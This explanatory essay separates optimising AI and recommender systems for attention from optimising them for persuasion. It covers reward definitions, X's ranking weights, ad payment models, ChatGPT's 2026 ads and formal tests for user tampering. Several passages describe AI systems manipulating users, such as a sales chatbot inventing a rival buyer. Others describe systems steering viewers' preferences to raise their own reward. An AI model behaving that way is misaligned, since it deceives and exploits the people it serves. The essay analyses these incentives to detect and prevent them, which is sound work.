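# Optimising for attention and optimising for persuasion: how to tell them apart and judge their risks

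## What it means to optimise for attention or for persuasion

Optimising for attention means tuning a system so that people look, click, stay or return, while optimising for persuasion means tuning it so that they adopt a chosen belief or take a chosen action. Software companies do both, sometimes in the same product, and critics often don't distinguish between them.

A short-video feed is an example of attention optimisation. When one clip ends, the software plays another, chosen by predicting how long that particular viewer will keep watching. Engineers compare versions of the feed by total viewing time and keep the version that produces more. They do not consider in this comparison whether the clips changed what the viewer thinks.

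A chatbot on a furniture shop's website can be optimised for persuasion. It asks what the visitor is looking for, suggests a sofa and answers the worry about the price. The shop scores it by whether the visitor buys, not by how long or pleasant the conversation is. Such a chatbot takes deliberate work to build. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), which reports on a sales agent trained on commercial conversations, points out that developers train general-purpose assistants to be helpful and agreeable, and that the weaker models behave like passive question-answering bots on sales benchmarks.

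### The terms

The *reward* is the quantity that people train, tune or pay a system to increase. For the feed it is minutes watched, and for the chatbot it is purchases. *Learning to Sell* (2026) uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) to train a bargaining agent to increase the seller's surplus, roughly what the seller gains from its deals.

A reward can also refer to belief directly. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) scores a conversation $\tau$ of $T$ messages as

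$$J_{\text{pers}}(\tau) = \mu_T - \mu_0,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the strength of a person's belief in some claim before the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\mu_T$ is its strength at the end. Someone who starts at 0.4 and finishes at 0.7 yields a score of 0.3. The formula is indifferent to method, so a threat that moves the person by 0.3 scores as well as a good argument. The paper therefore adds a second score, $L(\tau)$, for how acceptable the persuasion strategies were, and requires it to stay above a floor. The feed's reward has no term like $\mu$ in it anywhere.

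*Engagement* is the recorded behaviour that operators use to measure attention, such as clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits. Replaying a clip three times in disbelief counts as engagement. A *conversion* is a purchase, sign-up or other action that an advertiser counts as success, such as the visitor buying the sofa.

Counting conversions overstates a system's effect, because some visitors would have bought the sofa anyway. Suppose the shop hides the chatbot from a randomly chosen tenth of its visitors. These visitors are a *holdout group*, people whom the operator randomly excludes from a feature or message to measure its effect. If 5% of visitors with the chatbot buy something and 4% of the holdout group do, the chatbot's *incremental effect* is one purchase per hundred visitors, whereas counting all conversions would give five. The incremental effect is the beliefs or actions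 that would not have occurred without the system, and measuring it always requires a comparison with people who were not exposed. The before-and-after score above lacks this comparison, so it may include changes in belief that the messages didn't cause, although other causes are less likely to interfere during a single short conversation than during a six-week campaign.

A *side effect* is a change in users that a system causes but gains no reward from. If the feed leaves a viewer gloomier about her city but this doesn't affect how long she watches, her gloom is a side effect. A system has an *incentive to change the user* when it earns more reward because the user's beliefs or tastes have changed. The feed has this incentive if gloomy viewers watch more news clips, even if nobody planned it. The forum discussion *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* mentions a possible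 real instance, Facebook's experiments with reinforcement learning for adjusting notifications, where the incentive would exist at least in theory, depending on which facts about the user the method takes as input.

*Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, as when the sales chatbot invents a rival buyer for the last sofa. Its definition is disputed, notably over whether manipulation has to be covert. Persuasion is broader. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) include appeals to evidence and sound argument, and observe that people willingly pay weight-loss programmes and educational coaches to persuade them. So a system optimised for persuasion isn't necessarily manipulative.

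*Agency* is a person's ability to form aims, direct attention and act on reasons they would endorse. Someone who opens a video app to learn a guitar chord, learns it and closes the app has exercised agency. A feed optimised for attention can interfere with her agency by keeping her watching longer than she intended, and a chatbot optimised for persuasion can do so by getting her to spend money for reasons she would reject when calmer.

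### Where the distinction comes from

The idea that attention is a resource others might compete for goes back at least to Herbert Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reprints his illustration. His neighbours had bought their daughter two rabbits, which turned out to be a male and a female, and as rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce. Information consumes its recipients' attention in the same way, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Simon concluded that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, and he suggested that his friends include their reading time when working out what a newspaper costs them.

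Simon wanted systems that save attention. An information system helps an organisation, he argued, only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A feed tuned for viewing time turns this around, since the viewer's attention is the thing the operator sells. George Loewenstein and Zachary Wojtowicz, in a 2025 review of the economics of attention from which Conversable Economist quotes, say that search and social media companies make their revenue through engagement, which amounts to "attracting and redirecting individuals' attention". (Some economists expect a further step to an "intention economy", in which firms use information to influence what people intend.)

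Simon also passed on his father's rule about persuasion, which was never to sign in the presence of a salesman. He valued the rule because it gives the listener time to think. A fast talker can make an argument faster than the listener can check it, and the listener often finds the flaw the next day. A chatbot that closes the sale within the conversation takes away that extra time to check.

Well before Simon, advertising theory placed attention and persuasion in a single sequence of attention to the advertisement, interest, desire for the product and action, meaning the purchase (AIDA). *How Advertising Works* calls this probably the first formal advertising model and repeats the usual attribution to E. St. Elmo Lewis in 1898. *The origin of AIDA* (Iwamoto, 2024) examines the primary sources, finds no evidence that Lewis devised the model around that date, and credits Arthur Frederick Sheldon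 and Frank Dukesmith instead.

The sequence helps to explain why people confuse the two kinds of optimisation. The operator of the video feed is rewarded at the first step and sells the attention to advertisers, who care about the last. The shop is rewarded only when the visitor acts, so it needs attention only as a means. The sequence also suggests that moving a person along the early steps will tend to move them along the later ones, but there is some evidence against this. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured how conversations with an AI changed both people's support for petitions and whether they signed them. The two effects were uncorrelated (r = 0.05). In one of its studies, giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for producing signatures. Persuasion optimisation covers both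 chosen beliefs and chosen actions, but success at one doesn't imply success at the other.

Research on news supplied the other half of the distinction. Bernard Cohen wrote in *The Press and Foreign Policy* (1963) that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw tested this idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues regardless of what politicians were saying, and compared the answers with coverage in the newspapers, magazines and broadcasts serving the town. The correlation between the emphasis on issues in major news items and voters' judgement of their importance was 0.967. McCombs and Shaw noted that this did not prove the media had caused the voters' ranking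 of the issues.

Attention and opinion are less separate than Cohen's distinction suggests, so we can't assume that optimising for attention is harmless to beliefs. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) reviews later work suggesting that when the media emphasise an issue, they also supply the standard by which people judge candidates. It also describes a case from Texas, where the share of poll respondents naming crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, while the crime rate was falling. The rise in concern tracked the pattern of newspaper coverage (a correlation of 0.70). The evidence is correlational, but it makes it plausible that a system which only steers what people look at can alter what they believe about the world.

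### Side effect or aim

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew the modern form of this distinction in an online exchange about recommender systems, the software that selects items for feeds. He wrote that there is a big difference between saying that recommenders cause polarisation as a side effect of optimising for engagement and saying that "we might design tools that explicitly aim at persuasion / propaganda".

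Shah was confident that people could eventually build the persuasion tools if they tried, but he left open whether they would try and what the tools would do. He was much more sceptical of the claim about engagement. Another participant argued that the billions companies spend on systems to maximise time on their platforms were alone an obvious reason for concern. Shah replied that such an incentive justifies raising the hypothesis but not concluding that it is probably true, and that the data he had seen did not favour it. His correspondent on persuasion tools, who was considerably more worried about propaganda, said he also wasn't at all confident that engagement optimisation increases polarisation.

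Vendrov and Nixon wrote in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that engagement metrics lead to side effects including political radicalisation. A comment from Shah under the essay led them to add a note in October 2021 conceding that the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative".

### Four cases

We can classify a system by what its operators optimise and, separately, by what happens to its users, which gives four cases.

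| | Users' beliefs or actions change | They do not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Operators optimise for attention** | Attention with belief change | Attention without belief change |
| **Operators optimise for a chosen belief or action** | Successful persuasion | Failed persuasion |

Optimising for attention can also change what people believe. For example, a feed keeps serving a viewer clips of street robberies because she watches them to the end, and after some months she wrongly believes that robbery in her city is rising.

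*Attention without belief change.* The same feed keeps her brother up past midnight watching football highlights. He loses sleep, which may matter a good deal to him, but his opinions don't change.

*Successful persuasion.* An AI talks with people about a petition, and more of them sign than would have otherwise, as happened in the experiments on political action described above.

Joseph Trenaman and Denis McQuail studied a case of failed persuasion, the British general election of 1959, in which the parties campaigned on television. McCombs and Shaw report that the pair found little or no change in attitudes on significant issues. Viewers knew what the politicians were saying but didn't necessarily take it at face value.

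A medium that fails to persuade in one election may succeed in another. Five years later, in the 1964 election, Jay Blumler and McQuail found that heavy exposure to Liberal party broadcasts was associated with warmer attitudes to the Liberals among viewers whose motivation to follow the campaign was weak or middling. Exposure was not random, so the broadcasts may not explain all of the association. A campaign that moves its audience in the opposite direction also counts as failed persuasion, and the backlash is a side effect because the sender gains nothing from it.

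The cases apply to one reward at a time. A platform that ranks videos by viewing time and advertisements by purchases has two rewards, and each should be classified separately in the table.

### Testing aim and effect separately

Neither of these facts can be reliably inferred from the other. In their original paragraph, Vendrov and Nixon inferred effects on users from the existence of a powerful optimisation process. People also reason in the opposite direction, when they see a polarised public and conclude that someone must have built a system to polarise it.

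Many systems with a persuasive aim have little effect. *How Advertising Works* starts from the observation that companies spend much of their advertising money on ineffective campaigns. The effect can also fall sharply while the aim stays the same. *Selling in the Wild* cites a 2019 field experiment in which sales chatbots matched proficient human workers when customers did not know they were talking to a machine. Telling customers beforehand cut purchases by more than 79.7%. The reward was the same in both conditions, so nobody could have predicted the drop by inspecting it.

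El-Sayed and colleagues also note that chatbots can persuade people even when their developers did not design them to. An examiner who reads only design documents could easily miss such cases. An examiner who measures only effects would pass a propaganda tool that has no effect this year, even though its operators would go on improving it. Draft European Union wording that El-Sayed and colleagues quote would have covered certain manipulative techniques with either the "objective" or the "effect" of materially distorting behaviour.

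An examination of a real system therefore has several steps, and they have a natural order:

1. **Reward.** Find out what quantity the operators train, tune or pay the system to increase.
2. **Incentive.** Work out whether the system would earn more of that reward if users' beliefs or tastes changed. This has to follow the first step, because a change in users is a side effect only relative to some particular reward.
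3. **Measured effect.** Compare people who used the system with a holdout group, and measure beliefs and actions separately.
4. **Classification.** Place the system, or each of its parts, in one of the four cases.
5. **Risk.** Judge how much damage it could do to users' beliefs and agency, including damage it could do if it became more effective.
6. **Remedy.** Choose a rule or design change that acts on the actual cause. A ban on persuasive intent would do nothing about a side effect of viewing time, and a cap on viewing time would hardly trouble a chatbot that makes its sale in four minutes.

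## Finding out what a system is rewarded for

Companies rarely tune a whole product towards one number. Engineers may train a model on one quantity, rank items by another and judge new versions by something else again, while the sales department charges customers for an event that appears in none of these. An examiner who stops at the first number can easily misclassify the system, so it is worth collecting all four:

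1. **Training reward.** The quantity that engineers use to adjust the model. Research papers and technical documentation sometimes state it.
2. **Ranking formula.** The rule by which the running system chooses what to show, including its weights. Code releases are the best source.
3. **Launch metric.** The number that decides whether a proposed change ships. It is usually the hardest to find, because it sits in internal reports on experiments.
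4. **Payment event.** The event for which the customer pays. Price lists and help pages for advertisers state it openly.

When the four disagree, the examiner should ask which decisions each one controls. Suppose a feed uses a model that learns to predict whether a viewer will reply to a post. In training, the model is rewarded equally for correctly predicting a reply or silence. The preference for replies comes only from the ranking formula, which puts posts with a high predicted chance of a reply at the top. The formula is therefore much better evidence of what this feed favours than the training reward is.

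The furniture shop's chatbot could mislead an examiner in a different way if the shop trains it on customers' ratings of helpfulness, but every month tests two versions and keeps the one that sells more sofas. After a year, the shop would have optimised the chatbot for purchases, even though it never trained it on them. In this case, the examiner should classify the chatbot by its launch metric, sofa sales.

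The payment event is weaker evidence than the other three of what the software has been doing, but it gives the company a reason to change them. If a feed ranks posts by predicted replies and its advertisers pay per purchase, we should conclude that the feed is currently optimised for attention and that its owner has a financial reason to add purchases to the formula. Where the launch metric is unknown, the classification stays provisional, even if the company has a mission statement.

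### How a feed turns predictions into a ranking

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that almost every large platform ranks by engagement because clicks and replies arrive within moments. A company may want loyal users and advertising revenue, but nobody can trace next year's loyalty back to one post, so these goals don't help software pick the next post for one person. Platforms differ mainly in the behaviour they predict. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and then changed to expected watch time, under which a viewer who leaves after a minute counts for one minute.

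X, formerly Twitter, offers the most detailed public example. It published ranking code in January 2026 but withheld the weights, according to VentureBeat. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who called the code "redacted" and worried that such releases give only a pretence of transparency. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added the working weights on 13 August 2026.

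For each post, X's model makes about sixty predictions about one particular viewer. The ranking software then adds them up:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_a w_a\,p_a(u,i)$$

Here $p_a(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that viewer $u$ will take action $a$ on post $i$, and $w_a$ is the weight X has set for that action. A few predictions are quantities rather than probabilities, such as the number of seconds the viewer will spend on the post.

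Social Media Today lists the main weights. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20. Replying, quoting and sharing by private message have weights of about 5 each, following the author 4, reposting 1 and liking 0.5. Unwelcome reactions have negative weights: −234 for reporting a post, −59 for muting, −43 for tapping "not interested" and −31 for blocking. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which goes through the code in detail, adds that each second of viewing time has a weight of 0.004.

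The following table applies some of these weights to an invented post and viewer.

| Predicted behaviour | Weight | Prediction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 20 seconds | 0.080 |
| Report | −234 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| **Total** | | | **0.103** |

A one-in-two-thousand chance of a report takes away more than the likely like and the possible reply contribute together. If this viewer's chance of reporting the post doubled, the total would fall to −0.014. The software squeezes negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, so the post would rank below every post with a positive total. (The arithmetic is only illustrative. As JOPR cautions, the contribution of viewing time in real requests also depends on how the model scales its predictions.)

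The weights in the code multiply predictions about one viewer and do not count actions that other people have already taken. Many readers of the code therefore made a mistake when they divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov's headline, that copying a link is 40 times as valuable as a like, is easy to misread in a similar way. According to a comment in the code, the weights also allow for how common each action is, since a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score at all. If a viewer is a hundred times as likely to like a post as to copy its link, the like contributes two and a half times as much to the score, despite having one-fortieth of the weight.

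Several other rules change the total. X multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and reduces later ones further, down to a minimum multiplier of 0.25. It multiplies posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, which would reduce the invented post's score from 0.103 to about 0.077. It can also move one little-seen post from a small account up to around fifteenth place. If the viewer and the author follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20, though this adds little to the score when the model predicts that the viewer is unlikely to reply.

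All of these terms describe what a viewer does with a post or its author, and none describes what the viewer believes, so the formula is evidence of attention optimisation.

The formula is weaker evidence about the launch metric. X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch in an interview quoted by Slashdot that outsiders can run the ranker themselves. That lets them check how a given set of weights orders posts, but not why X gave replies a weight of 5. That choice depends on which metric X was trying to raise when it compared alternative weights.

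An examiner should also note the date of any formula, because the weights change. According to an analysis relayed by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), a reply had 27 times the weight of a repost in the formula Twitter released in 2023. In August 2026, a reply had five times the weight of a repost. The 2023 formula also apparently left out predictions about passive behaviour, such as pausing over a post. An earlier commentary from the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed this, arguing that rewarding pauses amplifies trashy content that people can't help staring at but would never repost. The 2026 formula does reward viewing time, which makes the largest positive contribution to the score in the invented example above.

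### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The name of a metric can be a poor guide to the reward. In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", saying it wanted to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. Narayanan reconstructed the formula from Facebook's public descriptions and documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. The formula had much the same structure as X's. Software predicted the probability of each kind of interaction, such as a like, comment or reshare, multiplied it by a weight that Facebook had set by hand, and added up the results. It then adjusted the total for how close the viewer was to the person posting. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) gives a multiplier of 0.3 to 0.5 for indirect connections such as non-friends.

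This sum doesn't distinguish a congratulatory comment from an insult. In 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Narayanan concludes that the change backfired, because divisive posts were gaining reach. He interprets the adjustment for closeness as an attempt to counteract optimisation for engagement, since a model that predicts interactions well would already account for whether a viewer responds more to friends or to brands. Facebook was apparently willing to give up some short-term engagement for user satisfaction that it couldn't measure post by post.

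Germano and colleagues built a mathematical model that suggests where such weights come from. In their model, a click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a like or share adds a further $\eta$. Popular items appear higher, and people are more likely to click on what appears higher. Raising $\eta$ increases total engagement, so a platform that judges its changes by engagement will choose a high value. A higher $\eta$ also favours extreme items, because the model assumes that people with extreme beliefs like and share more readily, an assumption for which they cite earlier studies of online behaviour. The model shows how a platform that uses engagement to decide which changes to launch can adopt a formula that spreads extreme material without anybody wanting to spread it. Finding out whether Facebook's change affected users' politics requires measurement.

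### What an advertiser pays for

Advertisers who want the same space usually compete for it in an automatic auction. In a *second-price* auction, the highest bidder wins but pays just above the next-highest bid. The Keyword, a trade site, gives the example of an advertiser who offers up to $5 for a click, beats a rival's bid of $3.20 and pays $3.21.

Most platforms also consider how likely people are to respond. A simple version multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a click. Suppose one advertiser bids $5 a click for an ad that 1% of people will click, and another bids $3 for an ad that 2% will click. The bids are worth $50 and $60 per thousand showings, so the $3 bid wins. At 20 clicks per thousand showings, a bid of $2.50 a click would have matched the losing ad's $50, so the winner pays just over $2.50 a click.

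Advertisers pay for one of three events:

- **Impressions.** The advertiser pays each time the ad appears, normally at a price per thousand (CPM). The platform earns the same whether or not anyone reacts, and it earns more when people stay longer and see more ads.
- **Clicks.** The advertiser pays when someone clicks (CPC). The platform gains from ads that attract clicks for any reason. Narayanan attributes the once-common ads showing earwax and toenail fungus to this kind of optimisation. So few people click on ads at all that a handful of clicks out of morbid curiosity registers as success, and the software has no record of everyone else's disgust.
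- **Conversions.** The advertiser pays only when someone buys, signs up or takes another agreed action (CPA). The platform now bears the cost of every showing that leads nowhere, as The Keyword points out, so its income depends on predicting who will act.

A system can optimise for one event while the advertiser pays for another. OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, a help page for advertisers on ChatGPT, explains that an advertiser can ask for purchases and still pay by the click or by the impression. If a shop offers at most $40 for a purchase, and the software predicts that one click in ten will lead to one, the shop can afford to bid about $4 for a click. OpenAI then charges for the click, whether or not the person buys. An examiner who looked only at the invoice would record that the system is paid for clicks. The optimisation target is better evidence in this case because it determines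 who sees the ad.

### Three invented ads

Suppose a platform shows each of three ads to 1,000 people and keeps a holdout group of another 1,000 for each ad.

| | Ad A | Ad B | Ad C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average viewing time | 40 seconds | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Clicks | 50 | 20 | 15 |
| Purchases | 5 | 30 | 12 |
| Purchases that would have happened anyway | 4 | 28 | 2 |
| Incremental purchases | 1 | 2 | 10 |

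Ad A has the most viewing time and clicks. Ad B has the most conversions, with six times as many purchases as A. Ad C has the most incremental purchases, although it has the fewest clicks and fewer than half of B's conversions. A platform could truthfully report that A, B or C was the best ad, depending on the metric it chose.

If advertisers pay $5 per purchase, the platform earns $25 from A, $150 from B and $60 from C. It therefore has good reason to show B as often as possible. B's advertiser pays $75 for each purchase that the ad caused, while C's advertiser pays $6.

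B earns so much because the platform showed it to people who were already about to buy. In its holdout group, 28 people bought without seeing the ad, compared with 2 in C's. Paying for conversions can therefore reward finding buyers rather than persuading anyone. If $p_1$ is the probability that a person buys after seeing an ad and $p_0$ is the probability that the same person buys without it, payment per conversion rewards a high $p_1$, whereas the ad's effect is $p_1 - p_0$. Someone whose chance of buying rises from 90% to 91% is worth far more to the platform than someone whose chance rises from 1% to 11%, even though the ad raised the second person's chance by ten times as much.

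A system tuned for conversions is harder to classify. It has a persuasive aim, but it can earn most of its reward without influencing people, so its conversion count is a poor measure of its persuasive power. A system rewarded for incremental purchases, those that would not have happened without it, would have a much stronger incentive to persuade. Its operators would need a holdout group to calculate that reward.

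What the system is rewarded for also depends on which purchases the platform counts. Ad B has 30 purchases but only 20 clicks, so if each buyer bought only once, at least ten of them never clicked. Platforms call a purchase a *view-through conversion* when someone sees the ad, doesn't click, and buys later. Counting these purchases captures some real influence that clicks miss, but it also lets the platform take credit for purchases by people who barely noticed the ad.

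The example treats its numbers as exact, but real holdout groups of this size would be too small, because the gaps between 30 and 28 purchases and between 5 and 4 could easily be due to chance. To detect B's effect with reasonable confidence, an advertiser would need more than 50,000 people in each group. Conversions are much easier to count, which is probably one reason they are so popular.

### ChatGPT's advertising in 2026

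OpenAI moved through these arrangements within a few months. It announced its advertising plans on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, where it promised that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Labelled ads would appear below the answers for adults on the free tier and the cheapest paid tier.

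The test began in the United States on 9 February. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the software matched ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads. Advertisers received only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. In this phase they paid per thousand impressions.

On 5 May, OpenAI began letting advertisers pay per click, as announced in its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) confirms that advertisers could previously buy only impressions. OpenAI had also recently begun to offer tools for reporting purchases and sign-ups, including a "pixel", a piece of tracking code on the advertiser's website. These tools matter because software can't optimise for purchases that aren't reported to it.

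OpenAI moved ChatGPT ads towards conversions in stages, and the outside reports need some care. At a May press briefing, OpenAI said that bidding on outcomes should come soon. About three weeks later, Digiday's *OpenAI turns on cost-per-action ads inside ChatGPT* reported that selected advertisers could pay only when a user took a specified action, though The Keyword noted that OpenAI had not publicly confirmed this. The broader change was to the optimisation target, as advertisers could now ask the system to favour clicks likely to lead to a purchase or another conversion, while still paying per click. Saffron Edge's *ChatGPT Ads Got a Real Bidding System*, a marketing agency's blog post, dates this change to 24 July.

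OpenAI has since brought back payment per impression, but an advertiser can now pay this way while the system optimises for conversions, including those that follow a view without a click. OpenAI recommends this on its help page and warns advertisers that choosing clicks will lower their conversions. The invoice may therefore look like one from February, although the software now selects viewers by their predicted chance of buying.

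By 31 August, click bidding and outcome-optimised bidding together made up most campaigns, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company put its annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion.

It also reported that one online retailer had earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, and that a technology partner had found that more than 80% of the traffic from its ads came from new customers. OpenAI selected both examples, and neither measures what the ads added. If two-thirds of the retailer's sales would have happened anyway, the ads brought in only as much revenue as they cost. The new customers may also have been about to buy, especially if they had just asked ChatGPT to compare products.

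Reports from outside the company are less favourable. Mindgruve (2026), an agency that took part in the trial from February to April, wrote that results "lagged the hype" and that volume was lower than expected. Digital Applied (2026), relaying figures from Adweek, gives click rates as low as 0.91%, compared with a benchmark of 6.4% for Google Search. These reports cover the first months of a new product, and a low click rate wouldn't show that the ads fail to produce sales.

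The most relevant assessment comes from Terence Einhorn of Measured, which partners with OpenAI to measure advertising efficiency. In Modern Retail's *Why ChatGPT ads won't likely impact holiday sales in a major way* (2026), he calls results so far "pretty bad" and puts the cost of a click at around six times Google's. He also says that brands end up showing ads to shoppers who were going to buy anyway, and that most of the sales are non-incremental, which is the problem with Ad B. Einhorn gives no figures for the share of such sales, so this is informed testimony that others can't check.

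OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user and selects ads through a separate auction. If so, only the ads are optimised for clicks and conversions, and the two parts of ChatGPT need separate classifications. OpenAI repeated its promise about answers in August, after most campaigns had moved to clicks and outcomes.

These pages show what OpenAI has promised, but not whether it keeps the promise. Advertising could affect the answers without any advertiser's name entering the model's instructions. For example, if OpenAI compared versions of ChatGPT and kept those that brought in more advertising revenue, ChatGPT would gradually favour answers that lead to shopping. OpenAI's published pages contain no evidence that it does this. In March it cited unchanged trust metrics, few dismissed ads and improving relevance as its reasons for expanding the trial, but didn't give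 the numbers. An auditor would need the launch metrics for the answers as well as the ads to settle the matter. Experiments can show how much sponsored recommendations in a chatbot's answers sway people, but not whether OpenAI allows them.

The boundary may also become harder to draw. OpenAI wrote in January that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions before deciding whether to buy, and in August that it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. If the operator of a conversational ad tunes its replies to increase purchases, the ad will have the same reward as the furniture shop's chatbot. The promise covers ChatGPT's answers, but OpenAI has not yet said whether those include an ad's replies.

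## Testing whether the reward favours changing the user

A feed like X's can still gain from changing users' beliefs or tastes, even though its formula has no term for them, because they affect how long people watch. Whether it gains depends on the numbers and on how far ahead the system plans.

### The attached user

Suppose a feed fills each session with one of two kinds of video. Users watch news for 10 minutes. Neutral users watch videos about a celebrity court case for only 8 minutes, but one viewing makes them attached to the topic, and attached users watch for 15 minutes. The reward is the total minutes watched over ten sessions.

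A system that looks one session ahead compares 10 minutes with 8 and shows news. The user stays neutral, so the comparison comes out the same way every time, and the system earns 100 minutes. A system that plans ahead gives up two minutes in the first session and then shows the topic to an attached user nine times:

$$8 + 9 \times 15 = 143.$$

The software doesn't need to plan far ahead, because the topic already produces more viewing time than news over two sessions (23 minutes against 20). It also doesn't need a concept of attachment, as long as it has learned from past records that long sessions tend to follow a first viewing of the topic.

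Suppose instead that the topic holds everyone's attention for 12 minutes, whether or not they are attached to it. Both systems show it, because 12 is more than 10, and both get a reward of 120 minutes. The user still becomes attached, and may come to believe that celebrities spend most of their time in court, but this is a side effect that adds nothing to either system's reward.

In both versions, the planning system's users watch the topic and become attached, so an examiner who looked only at the users could not tell the versions apart. The examiner can distinguish them by asking whether the system would choose differently if the user could not change. In the attached-user example, an unchangeable user would watch the topic for 8 minutes every time, so the system would switch to news. In the twelve-minute variant, the system would keep showing the topic.

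| | Looks one session ahead | Plans ahead | Plans ahead, user cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attached-user example** | News, 100 minutes | Topic, 143 minutes | News, 100 minutes |
| **Twelve-minute variant** | Topic, 120 minutes | Topic, 120 minutes | Topic, 120 minutes |

In the attached-user example, the short-sighted system shows news whether or not the user can change, so the test finds no incentive to change the user. An examiner who knows only that a feed maximises viewing time therefore can't complete the test without also finding out how the system learns. A system without the incentive can still do the same damage. If the short-sighted system shows the topic once by accident, the user becomes attached, and the system then keeps showing the topic because it brings 15 minutes of viewing rather than 10.

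Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a formal version of the test. Let $\pi$ be the system's learned *policy*, its rule for choosing what to show in each situation. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans say the system exploits "user tampering" if $\pi$ and $\pi'$ choose differently in any situation. The comparison requires training the system again. Testing the finished system on users whose preferences can't change isn't enough, because it might keep making the same recommendations that increased its reward in training.

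The test detects an incentive to change the user, which may be harmless. An app for learning the guitar might start with dull exercises because people who know a few chords practise for longer. It would choose differently for a user who could never learn, but few users would object to the change it causes. The same test applies to chatbots that developers train on users' approval.

### Drawing the incentive as a diagram

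Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, derive incentives from a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the system's decision and its reward. In their diagram of a feed, the posts it shows affect the user's opinions, and both posts and opinions affect clicks, which are the reward. An *instrumental control incentive* is an incentive to control a variable as a means to reward. They prove that a diagram allows one exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. Since a path runs from posts through opinions to clicks, the feed may gain by influencing opinions. For example, emotional users' clicks may be easier to predict, in which case posts that stir up strong emotions would raise the click rate.

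The diagram has to include opinions even though the software never records them. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics.

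In the twelve-minute variant, the videos affect attachment, but attachment doesn't affect the minutes watched, so there is no path and no incentive. Where a path does exist, it shows only that some set of numbers would produce an incentive. To check the actual numbers, Everitt and colleagues ask whether

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}\,],$$

given what the system observes when it decides. Here $\pi^*$ is a policy that earns as much as possible, $\mathcal{U}$ is its reward, and $X$ is the variable that the system might control. $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is what the same policy would earn if $X$ were as some decision $d$ would have left it. (The inequality has to hold for every optimal policy.) In the attached-user example, let $X$ be the user's taste and $d$ the decision to show only news. The best policy shows the topic and earns 143 minutes. If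 the user's taste were as ten sessions of news would have left it, the same videos would earn 80. The numbers differ, so the incentive exists. In the twelve-minute variant, both are 120.

This definition covers some cases that the unchangeable-user test misses. Suppose the topic holds neutral users for 12 minutes and attached users for 15. The planning system shows the topic whether or not the user can change, but it gets 147 minutes from a changeable user and 120 from an unchangeable one. Changing the user increases the reward, although it doesn't affect what the system shows. If the news improved enough to hold people for 13 minutes, the system would show news to an unchangeable user and the topic to a changeable one. An examiner should therefore compare the system's rewards for the two kinds of user as well as its choices.

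Everitt and colleagues also suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the feed for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. The feed could not raise this number by changing the user, as long as the model's predictions don't reflect the effects of earlier posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans see a practical difficulty. If someone becomes interested in politics for reasons of her own, a feed tied to an old model of her tastes will keep showing her very little of it. Engineers can update the model, but then it will also pick up any interests the feed created.

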